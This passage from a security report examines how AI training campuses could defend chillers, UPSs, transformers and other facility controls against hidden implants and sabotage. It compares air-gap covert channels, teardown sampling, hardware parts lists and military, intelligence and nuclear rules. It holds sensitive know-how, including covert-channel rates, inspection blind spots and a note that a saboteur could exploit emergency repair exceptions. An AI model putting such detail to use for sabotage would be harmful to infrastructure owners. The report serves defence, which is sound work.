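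| Kasmi and colleagues | In | Over 5 meters | 2.5 bits/second (expected) | 13 seconds |
| Ultrasound | Both | 19.7 meters | 20 bits/second | 1.6 seconds |
| Fansmitter | Out | Up to 8 meters | 600 to 900 bits/hour | 2 to 3 minutes |
| HVACKer | In | 3 meters | 40 bits/hour | 48 minutes |
| BitWhisper | Both | Up to 0.4 meters | 1 to 8 bits/hour | 4 to 32 hours |

All these channels are far too slow for stealing a large model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 8 trillion bits of weights. Copying them would take about 250 years at the fastest rate in the table, and about 23 million years over a channel as slow as HVACKer.

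Defenses against weight theft take advantage of this difference in size. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief could not copy them out even if other protections failed. The limit is a sensible way to protect trillions of bits, but it would not stop a four-byte command from entering.

### Would any of this work on a real campus?

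There are good reasons to doubt that these methods could trigger an implant in an AI data center. The experiments took place in offices and laboratories, not among thousands of servers that heat the coolant and load the wiring far more than a test PC does. Most of them also sent data out, which is less useful to a saboteur than sending a command in. PowerHammer, for example, shows that a computer can put a signal on a power line, but not that a UPS could detect a signal sent from outside.

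This research is often criticized for assuming malware on the receiving machine, but that matters less here because an implant is by definition already in place. It is harder to explain how the attacker gets a transmitter close enough. Someone who can put a device within 40 centimeters of a controller could usually plug in a USB drive or switch the equipment off instead. HVACKer avoids this problem by using the building's air conditioning as the transmitter, but only if the attacker can reach it over a network. Mirsky and his colleagues conclude that the best protection is to disconnect the air conditioning from the internet too.

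Filtered power offers only limited protection. Guri and colleagues found that PowerHammer's signal passes through most power-line filters because they block only higher frequencies. The filters should work better against the interference that Kasmi and colleagues sent along the wiring, which uses higher frequencies. A UPS that continuously converts its incoming current should also remove much of any signal before it reaches the servers, but it would not protect against an implant in the UPS itself.

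Radio shielding also has gaps. *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, notes that magnetic signals from a processor can escape a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. A receiver has to be nearby to pick them up, so a strict ban on phones and other personal devices would remove most of that risk.

Monitoring temperatures is a promising defense against heat signals. Cooling systems keep server rooms at a steady temperature, so regular rises and falls in several places would stand out, as long as the sensors don't report through the compromised controller. Security software could also look for programs that constantly read a server's temperature sensors, though legitimate monitoring tools do this too. Signals on power lines are harder to detect, and Guri and colleagues doubt that monitoring would be reliable, because the lines are noisy and many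 ordinary programs make the load vary.

### What real attackers have used

Nobody has publicly documented a real attack that used one of these channels. In 2013, security researchers claimed to have found malware that linked isolated laptops by ultrasound. But ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 known sets of malware designed for air-gapped networks and found no actual or suspected use of covert physical signals. All 17 were for spying and relied on USB drives to carry data across the gap. The review could cover only malware that had been discovered, so it would not include a factory implant that had never acted. Still, attackers who can get a USB drive carried in have little reason to use a slower channel.

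USB drives can also carry commands to malware already inside an isolated network. SecurityWeek reports that some of the malware ESET studied received instructions this way. The method still worked years later, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, which describes how a group called GoldenJackal stole information from isolated European government systems at least three times.

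A trigger is therefore more likely to reach an isolated campus on a drive or a technician's laptop than through the air conditioning. Scanning the drive for malware may not help, because the trigger can be a few bytes in an ordinary settings file rather than a program. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping visitors' laptops away from the controllers, using machines that never leave the site, and having staff type in short settings by hand.

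## Can teardowns and parts lists find a rogue component?

An owner who can't be sure of intercepting a trigger can take equipment apart to look for the implant itself. Inspectors have a good chance of finding an extra part if they open the right unit and know what it should contain. Altered firmware is much harder to find, and inspections don't cover anything a technician installs afterward.

### An inspection, step by step

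The US Department of Energy tests energy equipment through a program called Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS). *CyTRICS* (Kleinheider, 2022) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory set up the equipment as a customer would, with the manufacturer's help, and record its condition before testing it. The program mainly looks for design and programming flaws, so a search for implants would add imaging and radio tests to its routine.

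Inspectors first compare the unit's ports, radios and network services with the manual and note anything extra. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, as the Department of Energy concluded about the two it found in Chinese-made inverters. If everything matches, that is still only weak evidence that the unit is safe, because firmware can be altered without changing any port or label.

Next, inspectors open the case, photograph the boards and identify the chips that store data, process it or communicate. An added cellular modem is fairly easy to spot because it needs an antenna. Inspectors could miss a chip with false markings, or a part that has a hidden function besides its normal one. Manufacturers seal some modules in resin, and inspectors may have to destroy those modules to see inside.

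X-rays show the wiring in a board's inner layers and the outlines of chips inside their packages, so they can reveal parts that photographs miss. Inspectors need a reference for comparison, such as the design files or a unit they trust. If the factory altered every unit in the same way, comparing two of them won't reveal the change. X-rays also can't show what a chip's circuits do.

Inspectors listen for radio signals by running the unit in a shielded room, where outside transmissions can't mask its own. But a cellular modem normally transmits only after it detects a tower, so it may stay silent in the shielded room. A small test tower in the room solves this problem, but the test would still miss a modem that stays off until a certain date.

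Firmware takes the most work to inspect. Inspectors copy it, preferably straight from the memory chip, because a compromised device could supply a false copy through its normal port. Some chips block reading. If inspectors get a copy, they can quickly compare it with the manufacturer's official release, which would expose a change made during shipping.

The comparison fails if the malicious code is in the official release. Inspectors then have to work out what the program does. Kleinheider writes that her team uses scripts to identify the files in a product's software, which often number in the tens of thousands, but that identifying firmware components is mostly manual work. Even careful inspectors may not be able to tell a deliberate weakness from a programming mistake.

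Finally, inspectors run the unit under a realistic load and record its network traffic and electrical behavior. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization, has sought a host site for an evaluation of two inverters in realistic use. It warns that equipment may communicate with manufacturers or other companies in ways the user can't see. Such a trial could reveal that traffic, but an implant that activates only under a condition the inspectors never create would behave normally. Few laboratories could supply the load for a multi-megawatt UPS or a large chiller, so inspectors would realistically have to test those on the campus before it opens.

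### What a parts list adds

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a list of the physical components in a product and who supplied them. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) proposes a standard format, which companies and federal agencies developed together. The product's manufacturer can list each part's maker, part number, factory location, version and date code.

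Many products contain assemblies that another company built, so the format links a product's list to the lists for its assemblies. A UPS manufacturer might list a network card it bought elsewhere as a single line, and the card's own list would show its processor, memory and any radio. CISA warns that important information can stay hidden at the assembly level. If the UPS manufacturer never asked for the card's list, the buyer would not learn about a radio on the card.

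The framework is voluntary and the manufacturer writes the list, but the list is good enough for many purposes. If the government restricts a supplier, an owner can search existing lists for that supplier's parts instead of asking every manufacturer again. The owner can also check whether UPSs from two manufacturers contain the same controller, in which case they may share its flaws.

A saboteur would leave an implant off the parts list, and so would an honest manufacturer that didn't know about it. An undeclared part can therefore be exposed only when someone compares the list with the hardware. With the list, an inspector who finds a radio can tell at once whether the manufacturer declared it. If not, the manufacturer has to explain the false list as well as the radio.

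CISA's framework for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) leaves how to verify them to future work. It identifies who provided a component's firmware but does not cover how to examine where that firmware came from. An accurate parts list would therefore not reveal altered code on an approved chip.

Part names can make a comparison confusing even when nobody is hiding anything. In one of CISA's examples, the same part number appears with two hyphens, with one and with none. In another, one description of a Samsung memory product covers 21 part numbers. An inspector has to resolve these differences before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

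Manufacturers may not have parts lists to provide. The Department of Energy's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* describes how Southern Company, an American utility, tried to collect bills of materials for one substation as an experiment. It needed lists for 38 devices from 17 vendors, and 60 percent couldn't provide them. Getting lists took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and tests showed that several were out of date. The experiment seems to have mainly covered software lists. Hardware lists would probably be harder to get, since CISA describes their format as less mature.

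### What has CyTRICS found?

CyTRICS researchers make their own parts lists from the equipment they take apart, so they don't have to rely on manufacturers' lists. The program began in 2018 and involves six national laboratories. The Department of Energy says it chooses equipment by the effect a failure would have, how widely the industry uses the product, and national security interest. The lists go into a shared database, so researchers who find a flaw in one component can look up which other products contain that component.

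The program's published results are vulnerabilities. Kleinheider reports flaws in GE protective relays, which the program found in its first year, and three flaws in Hitachi Energy products, which the manufacturer patched. One of the three involved digital certificate checks, and another involved how a device starts up. Idaho National Laboratory also lists GE flaws from November 2022, including one rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The program is credited about two dozen times in a database run by CIRCL, a computer security center in Luxembourg.

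None of the results on the laboratory's public list describes an implant, although the program looks for intentional compromise as well as accidental flaws. This is only weak evidence that implants are rare. Manufacturers volunteer for CyTRICS, supply the test units and help set them up, so one with something to hide could stay away or send a clean unit. None of the six industry partners (GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories and Westinghouse) is Chinese. The government might also keep secret any implant that was found, as it has done with the laboratory's findings on the transformer it seized.

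An AI company could use the same methods without the manufacturer's cooperation. It would buy its test units through an ordinary distributor, preferably under another company's name, or take them at random from its own deliveries.

### How many units should an owner open?

A teardown often ruins the unit, so owners can rarely open everything they buy. Suppose a campus buys 400 rack power supplies of one model, an attacker has altered 4 of them, and inspectors tear down 20 at random. They miss all 4 if every altered unit is among the 380 they leave alone. The chance of that is:

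(380 ÷ 400) × (379 ÷ 399) × (378 ÷ 398) × (377 ÷ 397) ≈ 0.81

The inspectors therefore have about a 19 percent chance of opening an altered unit. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to tear down 211 units, more than half the order.

| Altered units among 400 | Chance that 20 random teardowns include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 40 | 88% |
| 400 | 100% |

If the factory altered every unit, one teardown is enough, provided the inspector recognizes the change. Opening more units won't help an inspector who doesn't, because they all have the same change. If the factory altered only 4 units, the change is easier to recognize because inspectors can compare an altered unit with clean ones, but they probably won't open any of the 4. If they also had only a 50 percent chance of recognizing the change in each altered unit they opened, their overall chance of finding it would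 fall to about 10 percent.

Quick checks on all 400 units would help a great deal. Staff can weigh and X-ray the units, compare their firmware and measure their idle power draw without damaging them. Inspectors can then tear down any that differ from the rest, plus a few ordinary ones in case the whole order has the same alteration. They should choose the ordinary ones after delivery, so the supplier can't know which ones they will open.

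Sampling is of little use for the largest equipment. A campus may have only a handful of transformers and can't spare one for a destructive teardown, so inspectors have to concentrate on the electronics attached to each.

### Is screening worthwhile against a state that controls the factory?

Harris and Harris accept that screening hardware helps, but call it "not adequate" against a well-resourced attacker that controls major parts of the supply chain, as they say China does. They say they learned of sabotage techniques that support this view, but their redacted description doesn't show whether an X-ray or a firmware comparison would detect them.

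A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to fully control the supply chain, from mineral extraction to the final assembly and installation of every component. The official based this on risks seen in other programs to develop weapons of mass destruction. Harris and Harris think superintelligence will be such a weapon and that its builders should meet the same standard.

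The official is probably right that nothing less than full control could offer a guarantee, since no practical inspection can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function. Even full control might not be enough, because an employee of an American factory could also add an implant. It is also out of reach for campuses now under construction. Harris and Harris expect it to take years to bring critical supply chains to the United States or its allies, and they concede that perfect security is impossible and that security must be balanced against the speed of development.

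Inspection can still deter an attacker, because it makes an implant harder to carry out and more likely to be exposed. If owners routinely open equipment, adding a modem becomes too risky. The attacker has to alter a chip or the official firmware instead, which takes more skill and probably involves more people who might talk. One discovery could also lead other customers to search their own equipment and stop buying from that manufacturer.

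An attacker's risk of discovery grows with the number of targets. If an attacker put 4 altered units into an order of 400 at each of ten campuses, and each owner opened 20 units at random, the chance that at least one owner would open an altered unit would be about 87 percent. Each campus would still have an 81 percent chance of missing all four of its altered units, so inspection discourages widespread tampering more than it protects a particular site. Inspection is also less likely to deter a state that is already close to war and cares little about exposure.

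Harris and Harris similarly argue elsewhere in their report that security should be good enough to trace attempts to take down AI infrastructure to the attacker, who would then have to fear retaliation. Inspection records would help with attribution. If an owner keeps the photographs, X-rays and firmware copies from the first inspection, investigators can compare them with a machine that later fails. This may show whether someone altered the machine before delivery or on site, which would greatly narrow the list of suspects.

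Screening is worth paying for even though it can't show that a campus is free of implants. An owner can use it on equipment that has already arrived, whereas a trusted supply chain only helps with later purchases.

### Why a clean inspection expires

An inspection covers only the equipment as it was that day, and later updates, spare parts and service visits can all change it. If staff replace 5 percent of those 400 power supplies each year, after five years they will have installed 100 units that the first inspection did not cover.

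Parts lists also go out of date. CISA designed its format to describe a product at the time of sale, and suggests buyers may need a new list when the manufacturer changes the version it offers. A replacement board with the same part number may contain different chips, so staff should compare it with the photographs of the original before installing it.

Owners can't avoid the problem by refusing all updates, because old firmware may contain flaws that attackers already know about. The FCC faced the same difficulty when it banned new foreign-produced inverters in July 2026. It issued a waiver allowing models it had already authorized to receive software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List* (2026). The waiver lets manufacturers fix security flaws, but it also allows the code on an approved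 inverter to keep changing for years.

According to pv magazine, the Department of Energy recommended detailed firmware analysis and using US-based companies for operations and maintenance. A local company is less exposed to pressure from a foreign government, but its laptops can still pick up malware, as contractors' computers apparently did at Natanz. pv magazine USA's *U.S. inverter market faces policy, supply headwinds despite safe harbor pipeline* (2026) reports that the department also considers misconfigured domestic equipment a risk. A technician can misconfigure a device in a single visit, and a parts list would not show the change.

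In CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of the security company InfraShield argues that data center owners should treat the bill of materials as a "living threat surface". He wants tamper-evident shipping, a current inventory of every controller and its firmware version, and mandatory firmware attestation, in which a device provides cryptographic evidence of the code it is running. Knight's company stands to profit from this work, but the inventory is useful no matter who compiles it, because staff need to know the expected firmware version to notice an unexpected one. Attestation would not help if the malicious code came in an official update, or if an attacker had altered the hardware that produces the evidence.

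Owners can avoid some of the exposure. They can buy several years of spares with the original order, inspect them together and store them under seal, although the spares' firmware will need updating before use. Before and after each service visit, staff can copy the controllers' firmware and settings and compare the copies, using a computer that the technician never touches. Any difference that the work order doesn't explain is a reason to take that controller out of service and open it.

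## How do classified, military and nuclear sites protect their building systems?

The US Air Force requires technicians who service its building controls to use government computers instead of their own laptops, to help prevent service visits from compromising those controls. AI companies could borrow from these rules and from two other sets of US rules, one for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and one for nuclear power plants. Each set was written to address a different concern, so each treats power and cooling differently.

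| Regime | Main fear | How it treats power and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms for intelligence secrets | Secrets getting out | Mostly as paths through the wall |
| Military bases | A mission stopping | As control systems to secure, ranked by mission |
| Nuclear power plants | A release of radiation | As support systems, covered if their failure could affect safety, security or emergency response |

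An AI company has reason to fear both the theft of its models and the loss of its computing capacity, and rules written to prevent theft may do little to keep its cooling systems running.

### Rooms for intelligence secrets

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical specifications govern the rooms and buildings where US officials handle the most closely held intelligence. The draft SL5 standard for AI labs draws on these rules.

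The specifications treat ventilation ducts mainly as openings in the wall. An intruder might crawl through a large duct, so builders put bars across it and add a hatch so inspectors can look inside. Voices also carry along ducts, so builders may have to line them or fit baffles.

Metal ducts, pipes and power lines can carry faint electrical signals from the computers inside a building. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying these unintended signals and defending against them. If specialists judge the risk serious enough, they can require filters on power lines, a non-conducting section in a metal duct, or shielding around the room.

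These rules cover electricity largely because the burglar alarm needs it. The alarm must have standby power so that cutting the mains doesn't leave the room unguarded. An air conditioning failure doesn't expose any secrets, because staff can lock up their papers and go home.

The specifications require the owner to record which building controls serve the room and what outside connections those controls have. This could reveal a manufacturer's forgotten connection to the cooling system. But the requirement is a small part of the specifications, which are overwhelmingly about preventing information from leaking out.

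The Pentagon has separate documents for building secure rooms and for the cybersecurity of building controls, both included in the list of military construction rules in Whole Building Design Guide's *About the UFC Program*. An AI company that copied only the rules for secure rooms would get good walls and alarms but could still have an unprotected chiller.

### Rating controls by mission

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (UFC 4-010-06, 2023) sets out how designers must secure building controls. It applies to construction, renovation and repair projects with control systems that include a network, such as those for cooling, utilities, electronic security and fire protection.

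Designers rate each control system low, moderate or high according to how much it could affect the mission of the organization it serves. The same model of chiller might get a low rating at a gym and a high one at a command center.

The rating affects how much protection the designer has to build in. The department gives the invented example of a requirement to stop staff from altering a control system without permission. A written policy may be enough for a low-impact system, but the designer of a high-impact one may have to add barriers that still let authorized staff make necessary changes.

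The US Department of Defense gives specific guidance only for low- and moderate-impact systems, and expects high-impact ones to need custom requirements. The cooling of a frontier AI cluster would surely rate as high-impact for its owner, so the existing guidance is only a starting point. In *Implementing UFC 4-010-06 Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems* (2024), slides published by the Society of American Military Engineers, a Navy facilities official advises designers not to "cut and paste" from earlier projects. Data center companies do so when they reuse a design across campuses.

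A government official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before anyone can switch the system on. The department compares accepting that risk with sizing an air conditioner. A unit big enough for any weather would be oversized most of the time, so engineers accept one that is sometimes too small. They have well-established criteria for that compromise, but not yet for the similar one in cybersecurity.

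Too much security can also make a system less reliable. The moderate rating requires users to prove their identity with a government smart card, but the department thinks it is probably impossible to install a fire alarm system that meets this requirement. A custom system would cost more and be harder to test and maintain, and the contractors who installed it might know more about security than about fire alarms.

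These rules assume the building stands on a military site, so the designer can count the site's fence and guards as part of the protection. The department calls this inheriting a security control. A private campus has to provide its own fence and guards.

### The Air Force's 2026 guidance

On August 7, 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) reissued its mandatory rules for control systems that its civil engineers own. The rules cover controls for power generation and distribution, air conditioning, UPSs and fire suppression. The Air Force puts slightly more weight on keeping these systems available and working correctly than on keeping their data secret. Those priorities suit an AI campus's pumps better than ICD 705's do.

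Each base must keep an inventory of its control systems, with serial numbers, locations and firmware versions, and update it at least once a year. Engineers then work with the people who run the base's missions to identify the critical systems. The inventory only has to include equipment down to the level of controllers with IP addresses, so it can leave out sensors and simpler controllers on older kinds of wiring. However, a false sensor reading can cause errors at every level above it.

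The list in the previous edition (Department of the Air Force, 2024) named programmable protective relays, but the new list does not. Both lists are open-ended and include electrical distribution, so the rules probably still cover relays. An AI company should name relays in its own inventory, because a disabled relay is easy to miss.

Engineers are not allowed to connect control systems directly to the military's main classified or unclassified networks. Many systems instead share a network reserved for civil engineering. The Air Force describes this network as "logically-segmented", which normally means that settings in the network equipment, rather than separate cables, keep its traffic apart from other traffic. A mistake in those settings could therefore connect networks that appear separate on a network diagram.

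Critical systems should have as few connections as possible, and engineers should consider keeping them off the shared network. The Air Force requires a waiver for commercial internet connections and will not authorize control systems that use Bluetooth. It allows modems only on dedicated circuits within a base, or where a relay or similar mechanical barrier blocks access from outside. If the barrier is a switch that has to be closed by hand, an intruder on the telephone line can't make the connection remotely.

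The Air Force also tells bases to make sure their most important assets don't depend critically on the civil engineers' controls. An AI cluster needs cooling, but it could run without a central BMS if each pump and chiller kept running safely on its own controller. The owner could test this by disconnecting the BMS for a day before training starts.

### Keeping vendors' laptops away

The Air Force's contracts must ban vendors from connecting their own laptops, or a cloud service, to control systems for maintenance. Staff follow these steps to install an update:

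1. They download software from a trusted source, with a digital signature or another check that nobody has altered it, and copy it to a disc.
2. They scan the disc for malware on a separate computer.
3. They load the update from a government computer that has no unnecessary programs and has its Wi-Fi, cameras and microphones disabled.
4. They wipe or destroy the disc so that nobody can use it in another device.

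Staff also escort the technician, log the visit and keep a copy of the service record. Remote maintenance is a last resort that needs written approval. Staff must agree a time with the vendor, record the session and block access at all other times.

This procedure would probably have stopped many infected laptops and drives like those that appear to have carried Stuxnet into Natanz, but it can't detect malicious code in a manufacturer's official update. The scan catches only malware it can recognize.

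There is also an exception for emergency repairs, when the base's chief engineer may let a contractor use their own computer if no government computer is readily available. A saboteur could exploit this by causing a breakdown, when staff are under the most pressure to accept whatever laptop the technician has brought. An AI company could largely avoid this problem by keeping a clean, tested laptop for each manufacturer's equipment. The main costs would be software licenses and staff who know how to use the software.

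Other parts of the guidance call for more connection. New control systems must use open protocols, and their data must be in formats that allow "maximum data collection, centralization, and integration". This makes it easier to replace a supplier or spot a failing pump, but an intruder who reaches the centralized readings can also learn a lot about the base. To limit this risk, the Air Force requires encryption for data connections. Two Defense Department research programs, SERDP and ESTCP, warn that links to business networks expose facility controls to attack.

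### How far does practice follow?

In its guidance, the Air Force acknowledges that its bases still have security weaknesses. Some fire alarm systems send their reports by unencrypted radio, a risk the service formally accepted in March 2025, subject to monitoring and review. Older systems still contain simple network hubs, which pass every message to every device, and the Air Force wants bases to plan to replace them. It also promises further guidance on critical control systems.

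Monitoring is also incomplete. Military cyber defenders watch the shared civil engineering network, but the Air Force has not finished deciding who will watch the systems outside it. Staff scan isolated systems with a government laptop every 90 days, so malware that arrived just after a scan could remain for nearly three months before the next scan. The laptop crosses the air gap, so staff must clean it before and after each scan.

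Each Air Force base pays for its own security fixes, and no central office manages all of the service's control systems. Staff have to test patches before relying on them, but bases don't have to buy separate test equipment. Many requirements carry the lowest of four waiver levels, so a local commander can generally waive them. The contract ban on vendors' laptops has the strictest waiver level, but the duty to enforce it during a visit has the lowest.

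Staff at military bases brief the base commander every year on known weaknesses and the plans to fix them, and they file a record of the discussion. An AI company could do the same at almost no cost, and a campus manager who had signed such a record would find it harder to put off a repair indefinitely.

Only inspections and tests could establish how well an average base complies with the rules. It is also unclear whether the construction rules are still in force. One Department of Defense copy of the 2023 edition is stamped "cancelled", but the Whole Building Design Guide, an online library of building rules, lists it as active, and the Air Force still requires its use.

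The confusion may come from a wider reform. In June 2026, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) announced that the military had cut 25 core construction documents from 2,685 pages to 744. The aim, according to USACE's *Reformed Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) and Modernized Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG)* (2026), was to reduce costs by removing most requirements that went beyond ordinary building codes and industry practice. The Corps expected revisions of the remaining documents in the summer and fall, which may also shorten the rules on building controls.

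The Corps had reaffirmed those rules only four months earlier. USACE's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026) requires them for all control systems that the Corps designs or builds for its civil works, such as dams and locks. The Corps must include security in the design and test that the finished system matches that design. The owner must do everything else needed to get permission to operate. An AI company that hires a contractor to build its campus would face the same division of work.

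An AI company cannot expect contractors to fill gaps in the specification. The Department of Defense says a construction installer is responsible for meeting the contract but not directly responsible for cybersecurity. Designers can start from a US Army Corps of Engineers template, *Cybersecurity for Facility-Related Control Systems* (2024), but the Corps requires them to edit it for each project. If the company wants a pump that runs without the network, it has to put that in the contract.

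### How nuclear plants decide what to protect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rule for power plants, 10 CFR 73.54, bases its requirements on the functions a plant must be able to perform. Operators must protect the digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, as well as any support system whose compromise would harm one of those functions.

The rule therefore wouldn't normally cover a ventilation controller for an office, but it might cover a similar controller that cooled safety electronics that would fail if they overheated. To find such cases, the operator has to trace what each important function depends on, including its power and cooling.

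The plant still depends on pumps and electricity after the reactor shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The commissioners have also interpreted the rule to cover some equipment on the electricity-generating side, because problems there can force the reactor to shut down.

This method would suit an AI campus well, but the owner would first have to decide which functions matter. A list meant only to prevent permanent damage might be fairly short, covering protective relays, leak detection, overvoltage protection and the other devices that keep expensive machines within their limits. The list would include nearly every pump, breaker and battery on the site if the goal were to keep a training run going without a pause.

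Ranking equipment by mission is also difficult on an AI campus, because almost everything there serves the same computing. An air base, by contrast, can give its command center priority over its gym. Owners would do better to rank equipment by how long the campus would take to recover from losing it. A transformer with a long manufacturing wait would then rank above a pump with a spare on site.

Nuclear rules are strict and expensive to follow, since operators have to assess and document many devices. Operators also have to protect against attacks up to the level of an official "design basis threat". Its details are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the attacker it describes is as capable as the states that worry AI companies.

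### Starting from the worst consequence

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts with the few events that would harm the owner most, and it assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network. Most security reviews instead start with a list of software flaws and rank them for repair. Idaho's method has four steps, which an AI company might apply to its transformers as follows.

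- **Choose the consequences.** Managers and engineers agree on the worst events that an attacker could cause through digital equipment. One might be damage to several large transformers at once, with no spares available.
- **Map the dependencies.** The team lists everything that keeps the transformers safe, including relays, cooling fans, maintenance companies and the people who hold the drawings.
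- **Take the attacker's view.** Specialists work out what access and knowledge an attacker would need to cause the event, and where the attacker could get them.
- **Remove the path.** Engineers change the plant so that the event can no longer happen through software alone. They might add a thermal cutout with no firmware, which disconnects a transformer when it gets too hot.

The last step makes the method useful even against implants the owner hasn't found, because the thermal cutout would work whether the bad command came from a hacker, an altered controller or a careless technician.

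The method takes a lot of time from people who know the plant well, and it covers only the events they think of. It is a poor way to prevent ordinary interruptions, which have too many possible causes. The finished analysis is also a guide to the site's worst weaknesses, so the owner has to protect it as carefully as any other secret there.

### Getting readings out safely

Staff still need readings from isolated equipment. The Department of Defense lists four ways to connect a critical building system to a less critical monitoring network: hardwired signals, hardware gateways, firewalls and data diodes.

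Hardwired signaling uses a separate pair of wires for each piece of information. An open or closed contact can show that a pump has stopped, and a varying current can indicate a temperature. The wires can't carry a program, so malware can't spread through them. Hardwiring is a very strong defense for a few important alarms, but it would be expensive for thousands of readings.

A hardware gateway passes selected values between two networks that can't otherwise communicate. It can handle more readings than individual wires, but the owner has to trust the gateway's software. A firewall can allow traffic in both directions and is the easiest to change, but one bad rule or unpatched flaw may let an attacker through.

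A data diode, or one-way gateway, often has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. The sensor cannot send light back, so no mistake in the settings can reverse the flow of data. US nuclear plants commonly use these devices to send operating data from their most protected networks to business networks.

An outward-facing diode lets data out but not in, so the monitoring side can't request a lost reading again, and the sending side may need to transmit everything more than once. Remote staff can see a fault but can't correct it, and updates have to come in some other way. At many sites they arrive on a disc or USB drive, so the owner still needs the Air Force's rules on laptops. The diode also can't stop malicious code already inside a pump from triggering on a set date.

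### Protection and control without software

A mechanical protective device has no code to alter. Some turbines, for example, have a spring-loaded weight on the shaft that moves outward and shuts off the supply if the shaft spins too fast. The strength of the spring sets the limit, so an attacker would need physical access to the turbine to change it.

Non-programmable protective devices are less precise than programmable ones and can't report that they have stuck, so staff have to test them by hand. They may also shut down a healthy machine. The owner of an AI campus might accept an occasional needless shutdown to protect a transformer or turbine, but not a cheap pump.

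Manual operation lets staff keep a plant running when they no longer trust its controllers. The Air Force requires a manual override at critical facilities that depend on its building controls. The override helps against a compromised controller only if it bypasses that controller. A touch-screen button marked "manual" may still send its command through the same firmware, so engineers should trace the wiring from the switch to the motor.

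Manual control is too slow to save a running cluster from a sudden loss of coolant. It is more useful afterward, when it could let staff restart the cooling and resume training while investigators examine the controllers.

The Department of Defense's design rules also cover redundancy with independent control systems. Buying from different suppliers doesn't by itself make the controls independent, since two chillers from different companies may both take commands from one BMS.

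### What would work on a campus of hundreds of megawatts?

One-way gateways should scale very well. Suppose a campus has 100,000 sensors and each sends 8 bytes a second. The total is:

100,000 × 8 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 6.4 million bits per second

That is less than one percent of what an ordinary office network cable can carry. The owner would need gateways only where the facility network connects to another network, no matter how many pumps are on the facility network.

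The Air Force's rule on laptops also scales well. Its cost depends largely on how many manufacturers made the equipment the owner has to service, and a campus that doubles in size may still buy from the same ones. The larger site would need more staff to escort technicians, but they would cost very little compared with the computing.

Manual operation is harder to scale for coolant distribution units (CDUs) than for the main breakers, chillers and generators, which are far fewer. Meta's 150-megawatt cluster has about 83,000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 racks if each holds 72. With one CDU for every three racks, as in the Frontier supercomputer's cabinets, the site would have about 380 CDUs. If one person could look after ten, running them all by hand would take nearly 40 people on every shift. Newer CDUs may serve more racks, which would reduce the number of CDUs and operators needed. Even so,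 it makes more sense to give each CDU a simple fixed-speed mode and save the trained operators for the breakers, chillers and generators.

Filtering the power as a secure room does would be much harder. A filter has to carry all the current that the equipment behind it uses. For a balanced three-phase supply at 480 volts, ignoring losses, the current in each conductor is:

current = power ÷ (1.73 × 480 volts)

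A secure office that used 50 kilowatts would need about 60 amperes, while 100 megawatts of computing would need about 120,000. The owner would have to split that current among many filters, which would take up space, waste some power and add parts that could fail. Shielding is also harder at this scale, because large coolant pipes and power feeds have to pass through it. Both may be worthwhile around a small area that holds model weights, but neither would stop a chiller from carrying out a harmful command.

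The amount of mechanical protection a site needs depends on how many expensive machines it has, not how many chips. A campus might have thousands of racks but only dozens of large transformers, generators and chillers. Adding an independent cutout to each machine is fairly easy while it is on order. Adding one to a running machine is much harder, because someone has to shut the machine down, open it and perhaps get the manufacturer to agree that the warranty still applies.

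## Do plans for isolated AI training leave facility equipment out?

The four most important security plans for the most capable AI models give no specific requirements for protecting facility equipment such as chillers and transformers. RAND's 2024 report is about theft. NIST's draft on AI data centers leaves operational technology (OT) to a separate project, and the Foundation for American Innovation lists OT as a gap but makes no near-term recommendation about it. The draft SL5 standard is harder to classify because several of its general rules would cover a pump or a UPS if a data center's owner chose to apply them.

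### RAND's report and the objection to it

SL5, short for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes its method under the same title. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and defines five levels of security. SL5 is the highest and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

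Harris and Harris call the report a reasonable starting point for protecting weights, but object that its recommendations address only theft, "not attacks meant to disable or destroy computing infrastructure". They consider such attacks very cheap to carry out.

RAND describes its report as a study of how to protect model weights from theft by various attackers, which supports Harris and Harris on the report's scope. A study of theft doesn't have to cover pumps, but the omission matters when people use SL5 to measure a whole site's security. Harris and Harris list some of the recommendations, including an isolated network, rigorous device inspections and defenses against leaking signals. An owner might satisfy most of them without checking the controls on any chiller.

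RAND (2026) has since applied the same framework to protecting algorithms. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with data diodes and strictly separated systems. Its stated aims are the confidentiality and integrity of weights, algorithms and data. Security specialists usually add availability, meaning that a system works when its owner needs it. Sabotage of power or cooling is mainly an attack on availability.

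### What the SL5 draft protects

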